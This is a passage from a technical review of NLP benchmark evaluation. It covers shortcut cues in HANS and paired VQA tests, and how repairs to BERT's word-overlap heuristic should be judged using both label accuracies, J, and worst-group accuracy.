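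The two ways of generating pairs could have introduced a new cue. Word swapping keeps every word, whereas translation often replaces one, such as "formed" with "founded", so a model could learn that a replaced word means "paraphrase". To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues also paired swapped sentences with translated versions of the originals, which adds non-paraphrases with replaced words. The simple model's failure does not rule out remaining cues to how each pair was made, because that model can only treat similar wording as a sign of a paraphrase.

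### A balanced set that models can solve without the photo

Qi and Wang (2026), in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, describe a test in which the pairing itself left strong cues. Each pair has two yes-or-no questions about one photo, with opposite answers. A program that always answers "yes" gets no pair right, and random guessing gets 25% right. Yet classifiers given only the questions got both answers right for 67.3% of 747 pairs labelled by a person.

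One pair of counting questions is "Is there exactly one toilet in the image?" and "Are there exactly six toilets in the image?" Answering "yes" to singular questions and "no" to plural ones solves 91.3% of the counting pairs. This shortcut is possible because the wording differs between the two questions while the photo stays the same. The balanced VQA data pairs one question with two photos, so the wording can't reveal both answers.

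Qwen3-VL-8B, a current small vision-language model, got 87.4% of the pairs right. Cues in the wording could have accounted for much of that score, so Qi and Wang also report the model's accuracy on the 244 pairs that the question-only classifiers got wrong. It got 84.8% of those right, which implies about 89% on the others. The model's success therefore depends little on these cues. However, the model got 98% of the counting pairs right and the classifiers got 94%, so the counting questions are a weak test of whether it can count objects in a photo.

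The score also hides one clear weakness. Qwen3-VL-8B got 91.8% of the left-or-right pairs right but only 42.9% of the above-or-below pairs.

Pairs are especially vulnerable to wrong labels, since one wrong label spoils the whole pair. If 5% of labels are wrong and the errors are independent, a perfect model will fail almost 10% of the pairs. In a sample of 920 automatically generated pairs, Qi and Wang found that the stored labels disagreed with a person's answers for 16.6% of the pairs. Wrong labels are more common among a model's apparent failures, because a right answer scored against a wrong label counts as a failure. Of 100 apparent failures they checked, 37 had a wrong label.

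### Do small edits measure reasoning?

A model that answers both members of a pair correctly has responded to the edited detail, but it may have used a rule that works only for that kind of edit. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A model that fails on a set gets some cases near the original item wrong, but one that succeeds may still fail on other changes.

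The changes tested also depend on who makes them. When Kaushik and colleagues gave each film review to two workers, the words they replaced and the places where they inserted new ones overlapped by only 25.5% on average. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that minimal edits produce simplistic changes, so they generate looser rewrites. These add variety but change several things at once, which makes it harder to tell why a model failed.

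A model can also learn to recognise edited text. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to distinguish original film reviews from revised ones, and it was right 77.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing. On the NLI revisions, it did about as well as always choosing the more common class. Recognising an edit does not by itself reveal the label if workers revised equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. Recognising edits would help on a test where every edited item has an unusual answer, such as pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs.

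*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) regenerates the ordinary pictures with an image model too, so that the model being tested can't use the look of a generated picture as a sign that the usual answer is wrong.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) divides errors on altered images into answers that would be right for the usual version of the object and all other errors. A model that relies on what is usual should make mostly the first kind. Showing models the original and altered images together often reduced these errors but did not reliably eliminate them.

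The time and money needed to edit examples are a practical limit. The experts in Gardner and colleagues' study usually needed one to three minutes per edit, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples. Edits to sentences with full grammatical analyses took 15 minutes each. Kaushik and colleagues paid workers $10,778 for their two data sets.

Language models can now write some label-flipping edits. *iFlip* (2026), for example, uses three open models to do this for SNLI and two other data sets. Using models to check the results is riskier. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) compares models with human judges on 2,041 pairs of sentences in which one sentence is meant to be unacceptable. If the checking models and the tested models tend to choose the same sentences, the check will tend to remove the items the tested models would have failed.

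### Choosing between the methods

The overlap shortcut and a general preference for "entailment" both lead a model to give the two members of a pair the same answer. For a result like BERT's on HANS, examples without complete word overlap would therefore be more informative than pairs. If a model scores 70% on both labels, however, pairs could reveal a shortcut that the label split misses.

| Method | What it needs | What it detects | What it misses |
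|---|---|---|---|
| **Split by label** | Reliable labels and enough examples of each | A lean towards one answer | The cause of the lean, and shortcuts that favour different answers on different items |
| **Split by cue and label** | A named cue, and equally difficult examples of each label with and without it | Whether the lean depends on that cue | Cues that nobody named |
| **Label-flipping pairs** | Closely matched examples with opposite, reliable labels | Answers that don't change when the edited detail does | Why the answers don't change, and cues in the edited part |
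| **Balanced set** | Enough examples to make the cue equally common with each label | High scores that depended on the balanced cue | Other cues, and any lean towards one answer if only the average is reported |

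## Judging repairs by both accuracies

Researchers have tried to stop models from using the overlap shortcut by changing the training data, training method or input. They often judge such a repair by accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS. That accuracy can rise because the model has become better at distinguishing entailed from non-entailed pairs, or just because it answers "entailment" less often.

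Suppose a repair raises BERT's non-entailment accuracy from 12% to 70%. If entailment accuracy stays at 97%, the model has clearly improved. If it falls to 39%, J is still 0.09 and the model is just predicting "entailment" less often. Under signal detection theory, the break-even point is 57%, so whether a result between 39% and 57% counts as an improvement depends on the measure.

### Training on HANS-like examples

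McCoy and colleagues retrained their four models on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs built from the thirty HANS constructions. The new pairs equal about 8% of MNLI's size, and none of them appears in HANS. After retraining, BERT got nearly every HANS pair right, and ESIM came close. The repair did not reduce BERT's MNLI accuracy, which went from 84.1% to 84.4%, but it lowered SPINN's from 67.0% to 63.9% and DA's from 72.4% to 66.0%.

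DA's results show that a high score can require little grammar. After the extra training, DA correctly labeled 96% of the entailed constituent pairs and 100% of the non-entailed ones. It could do this without using word order because a single word often determines the label of those pairs. On the lexical overlap pairs, where order matters more, it correctly labeled 94% of the entailed pairs and 26% of the non-entailed ones.

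To check whether the models had memorised the templates, the researchers trained each model five more times, leaving out a different six constructions each time, and tested it on those six. In seven cases, they left out matching entailed and non-entailed constructions together. The table compares BERT's accuracies on these constructions, entailment first, with its accuracies after training on MNLI alone.

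| Construction left out | MNLI alone | MNLI plus other constructions | Change in J |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prepositional phrase** | 100 / 25 | 100 / 97 | 0.25 to 0.97 |
| **Relative clause** | 99 / 18 | 100 / 84 | 0.17 to 0.84 |
| **"Certainly" or "probably"** | 100 / 8 | 96 / 84 | 0.08 to 0.80 |
| **Clauses joined by "and" or "or"** | 100 / 1 | 100 / 44 | 0.01 to 0.44 |
| **Clause after "remembered" or "said"** | 99 / 22 | 43 / 98 | 0.21 to 0.41 |
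| **Main clause beside "although" or "if"** | 100 / 0 | 97 / 17 | 0 to 0.14 |
| **Clause after "because" or "if"** | 100 / 50 | 3 / 100 | 0.50 to 0.03 |

The first four rows show real improvements, because entailment accuracy hardly changed. In the last row, BERT's non-entailment accuracy rose from 50% to 100%, but only because it now rejected nearly every hypothesis of this kind, and so lost almost all of its ability to tell "because" from "if".

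BERT showed the same problem more clearly when the extra training pairs included only non-entailed passives, after which it scored 0% on entailed ones. When the extra pairs included only entailed passives, it got 0% of the non-entailed ones right, as it had when trained on MNLI alone. The other three models also scored 0% in both tests. All four apparently gave every passive the label that passives had in the extra pairs.

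BERT did not always do this. When its only training examples with objects joined by "and" were non-entailed pairs, such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" with "The presidents saw the tourists", it still classified all the entailed ones correctly.

BERT was tested on each of the thirty constructions after training without it. On average, it got 73% of the entailed pairs and 56% of the non-entailed pairs right, which gives a J of 0.28. J was 0.09 after training on MNLI alone and about 1 when the training data included every construction. Each figure comes from a single training run, so individual rows could change a good deal on retraining, but the gap between 0.28 and 1 is large.

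### Swapping subjects and objects

A much smaller amount of extra data can also help. In 2020, Min and colleagues took sentences from MNLI, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", and swapped subject and object to get "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They paired each original sentence with its swapped version, labelled the pair as non-entailed, and added up to 1,215 of these pairs to the training data. BERT's accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%, while its mean accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs in HANS rose from 28% to 73%.

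Entailment accuracy on the same part of HANS fell from 96% to 77%. J still rose from 0.24 to 0.50, so BERT did get better at these pairs, though by less than the 45-point gain suggests. The details vary by construction:

| HANS pairs | Without swaps | With 1,215 swaps | Change in J |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prepositional phrase** | 100 / 41 | 86 / 89 | 0.41 to 0.75 |
| **Relative clause** | 99 / 33 | 89 / 83 | 0.32 to 0.72 |
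| **Joined nouns** | 83 / 45 | 66 / 81 | 0.28 to 0.47 |
| **Passive** | 100 / 1 | 67 / 13 | 0.01 to −0.20 |
| **All subsequence pairs** | 99 / 5 | 85 / 23 | 0.04 to 0.08 |
| **All constituent pairs** | 99 / 13 | 97 / 18 | 0.12 to 0.15 |

Min and colleagues note that BERT correctly rejected 13% of the non-entailed passives with swaps, but only 1% with added passive sentences. However, with swaps it also rejected 33% of the entailed passives. It was therefore more likely to reject a passive pair when the hypothesis did follow, which undermines the comparison. The gain on subsequence pairs is also doubtful, because d′ fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 even though J rose slightly.

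The lean towards "non-entailment" is unsurprising, since every swapped pair had that label. Min and colleagues also tried a mixture of swaps and passives in which some pairs were entailed. With 405 examples, this mixture gave accuracies of 92% and 64% on the lexical overlap pairs, for a J of 0.56. They describe swaps alone as more effective than the mixture, which is true of non-entailment accuracy on those pairs. The mixture did better when both labels are counted, with 65% of all HANS pairs right compared with 62% for swaps alone.

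### Changing the training method

Other repairs add no HANS-like examples and instead change how the model learns from MNLI. *UNMASK* compares several that make use of surface patterns in the data, such as shared words:

- **Product of experts** trains a simple model that sees only the patterns and combines it with the main model, so that the main model has less reason to learn them.
- **Weighted product of experts** also weights the examples to offset the link between each pattern and the labels.
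- **Just Train Twice** needs no list of patterns. It trains a model once, then trains again with more weight on the examples the first model got wrong.
- **LEACE** erases the directions in a model's internal activations that encode the patterns.

These are BERT's accuracies on the three non-entailed sets and on HANS as a whole, in percent, with the standard deviation over three runs:

| Method | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | All of HANS |
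|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training** | 9.5 ± 9.8 | 1.4 ± 1.2 | 5.3 ± 0.9 | 52.4 ± 1.7 |
| **Product of experts** | 54.3 ± 18.9 | 15.3 ± 2.7 | 29.0 ± 1.9 | 63.8 ± 4.1 |
| **Weighted product of experts** | 55.5 ± 18.5 | 19.3 ± 5.3 | 34.7 ± 0.9 | 65.0 ± 4.4 |
| **Just Train Twice** | 34.2 ± 6.6 | 25.5 ± 3.6 | 34.0 ± 1.0 | 58.2 ± 2.1 |
| **LEACE** | 50.2 ± 12.5 | 35.8 ± 25.5 | 34.3 ± 12.7 | 57.3 ± 4.2 |

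LEACE has the highest average accuracy over the three non-entailed sets, at 40%, but it is a poor repair. Entailment accuracy dropped to 72%, and to 59% when the researchers applied LEACE to RoBERTa. It also lowered BERT's MNLI accuracy by about 15 points. The overall scores give a J of 0.15 for LEACE and 0.30 for the weighted product of experts.

According to the paper, every method except LEACE kept entailment accuracy above 97%, but the overall scores don't fit this. The weighted product of experts scored 65.0% overall and averaged 36.5% on the non-entailed sets, which implies about 93% on the entailed pairs. The same calculation gives about 85% for Just Train Twice. For RoBERTa with LEACE, the paper reports 59% entailment accuracy, but the overall score implies about 71%. The ranking by J is safer than any single entailment figure here, though it also depends on the overall scores being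 right.

The mean of 55.5% also has a standard error of about 11 points, because it comes from only three runs with a standard deviation of 18.5 points. The rise from 9.5% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two products of experts are too close to rank. RoBERTa got 74.5% of HANS right after ordinary training, more than BERT did after any of these repairs.

*UNMASK* also measured how much some repairs reduced the effect of editing the patterns out of a sentence pair. Retraining BERT on a sample in which each pattern was equally common with every label reduced the effect by 62%, compared with 52% for the product of experts. But the retrained model got 56.8% of HANS right, seven points less than the product of experts. A model can become less sensitive to known patterns without learning the grammar that HANS requires.

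### Adding meaning graphs to the input

The clearest change in lean comes from an attempt to give models more information about meaning. An Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) is a graph of who did what to whom in a sentence. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) used a parser to produce these graphs for MNLI and HANS, then trained BERT with and without them. The last two columns below can be calculated from the other two because the halves of HANS are equal in size.

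| Input | HANS accuracy | "Entailment" answers | Entailed pairs right | Non-entailed pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sentences only** | 52% | 94.7% | 97% | 7% |
| **Sentences plus AMR as text** | 47% | 13.4% | 10% | 84% |
| **Sentences plus AMR as a graph** | 49% | 13.1% | 12% | 86% |
| **AMR as text only** | 51% | 98.3% | 99% | 3% |

Adding AMR as text raised BERT's non-entailment accuracy from 7% to 84%, which would look like a large improvement if reported alone. But J fell from 0.04 to −0.06. BERT had switched from predicting entailment for nearly every example to predicting non-entailment for nearly every example. MNLI accuracy fell by only one point, so it didn't reveal the switch.

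One sentence in the appendix wrongly reports that the AMR-only models predicted "non-entailment" for about 98% of HANS pairs. The main text and the table of predictions both give 98% for "entailment".

The researchers prompted GPT-4o without further training. When they added AMR to the sentences, its HANS accuracy rose from 82% to 87%, and it answered "no" to 1,759 more of the 30,000 pairs. These figures imply that it got about 1,600 more non-entailed pairs right and only about 100 fewer entailed pairs right. Judged by both accuracies, this is a real gain on HANS.

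On roughly 10,000 MNLI pairs, however, accuracy fell from 91% to 75%, and GPT-4o answered "no" 2,274 more times. It must have lost about 1,900 correct "yes" answers and gained only about 350 correct "no" answers. Min, Yang and Wein explain that AMR exaggerates differences in wording. "Everything you're looking for is available" and "everything can be found" mean much the same but have very different graphs. Small differences usually matter in the non-entailed HANS pairs, so a model that gives them too much weight can do well on HANS and badly elsewhere. Judging a repair therefore requires both accuracies on ordinary text too.

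### Training on synthetic data

New training data can also make a shortcut worse. Developers increasingly train language models on text that other models wrote, and such text might repeat patterns in the data used to train those other models. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, trained the language model Llama-2-7B to write MNLI-style pairs and generated 1.8 million of them. They then trained NLI models on samples of these pairs, starting from models that had already been trained on anywhere from none to nearly all of MNLI.

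Complete word overlap occurred in 3.9% of the entailed synthetic pairs, compared with 1.6% of the entailed MNLI pairs. It was also more common among the non-entailed synthetic pairs than among the non-entailed MNLI pairs. As a result, the shortcut of labeling every completely overlapping pair "entailment" was only slightly more reliable on the synthetic data, where it was right for 92% of those pairs, compared with 90% in MNLI by the same count.

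Zhang and Pavlick expected HANS accuracy to fall while MNLI accuracy rose. This happened clearly only for the model that started with 20,000 MNLI examples. The model that started with nearly all of MNLI also lost accuracy on HANS, but the loss did not grow steadily with the amount of synthetic data. In most settings, adding original MNLI data raised HANS accuracy more, or lowered it less, than adding synthetic data did.

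As a check, they also built a deliberately biased set in which every entailed pair had complete overlap and no other pair did. Accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs dropped towards zero, so their method could detect a shortcut getting stronger. Ordinary synthetic data didn't seem to have that effect, at least for this model and task. The study reports accuracy on all of HANS and on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, but not on the entailed pairs, so its results don't show how much of any change came from a shift in the model's lean towards one label.

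### Worst-group accuracy

Many papers on repairs summarise their results with worst-group accuracy. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) gives a typical definition. Two labels and an attribute that is present or absent divide the test set into four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four accuracies, averaged over attributes if there are several. HANS has only the two groups with the cue present, so its worst-group accuracy is the lower of the two accuracies.

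Worst-group accuracy exposes a model like BERT, which would score 12% instead of 55%. But it ignores the better group, so a model with 60% on both labels scores the same as one with 99% and 60%. It also doesn't show which label is weaker. A coin toss scores 50%, higher than a model with accuracies of 99% and 41%, even though that model has a J of 0.40 and the coin toss has a J of 0. A repair can therefore raise worst-group accuracy substantially just by reducing the model's lean toward one label.

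*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision in more than 10,000 models trained on twelve data sets. Precision is the share of a model's answers of one kind that are right. Min and colleagues' swaps raised the lower accuracy on lexical overlap pairs from 28% to 73%. But if the model had the same accuracies on text where, as in MNLI, 89% of the pairs with complete overlap are entailed, the swaps would reduce the precision of its "non-entailment" answers from 46% to 28%, and its overall accuracy on such pairs from 89% to 77%.

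Whether that trade is good depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests that uses worst-group accuracy for toxic comments, lists one drawback of the measure as treating false positives and false negatives equally.

The worst group is often small, which makes its accuracy noisy. In one of *UNMASK*'s tests on MNLI, the worst group was the 87 neutral pairs with a negation word, so each pair counted for more than a percentage point. Three repairs of RoBERTa tied at 77.01% because each averaged 67 correct answers. *WILDS* tripled the size of its toxic-comment test set partly to measure worst-group accuracy more accurately.

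Worst-group accuracy can still help developers choose among models. Yang and colleagues found that picking the model with the best accuracy on its weakest label worked surprisingly well, even when nobody had marked which examples contained the cue.

### Whether the gains reach beyond HANS

A near-perfect HANS score after training on the HANS templates is weak evidence that a model has stopped using shortcuts in general, since BERT did much worse on constructions left out of its training. Tests on other material are more informative. McCoy and colleagues tested the fully retrained BERT on the comparisons of cats and dogs. Accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. Accuracy on the entailed pairs stayed at 100%, so the gain did not come from a general shift toward answering "not entailed". The researchers suspect that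 short sentences improved more because most HANS sentences are short.

The subject-object swaps are better evidence of general learning, because they come from MNLI text and contain only one kind of change. Min and colleagues contrast this with "inoculating" a model, which means training it on samples of the test used to evaluate it. BERT's J rose by about 0.3 to 0.4 on prepositional phrases and relative clauses, which the swaps were not designed to teach. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already encoded some information about sentence structure and needed only a few examples to start using it for inference.

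BERT improved mainly on one of the three parts of HANS. If it had stopped treating word overlap as proof of entailment, it should have improved on all three. It seems instead to have learned to use word order in certain constructions, while its answers to most passives, subsequences and constituents still depended little on the correct label.
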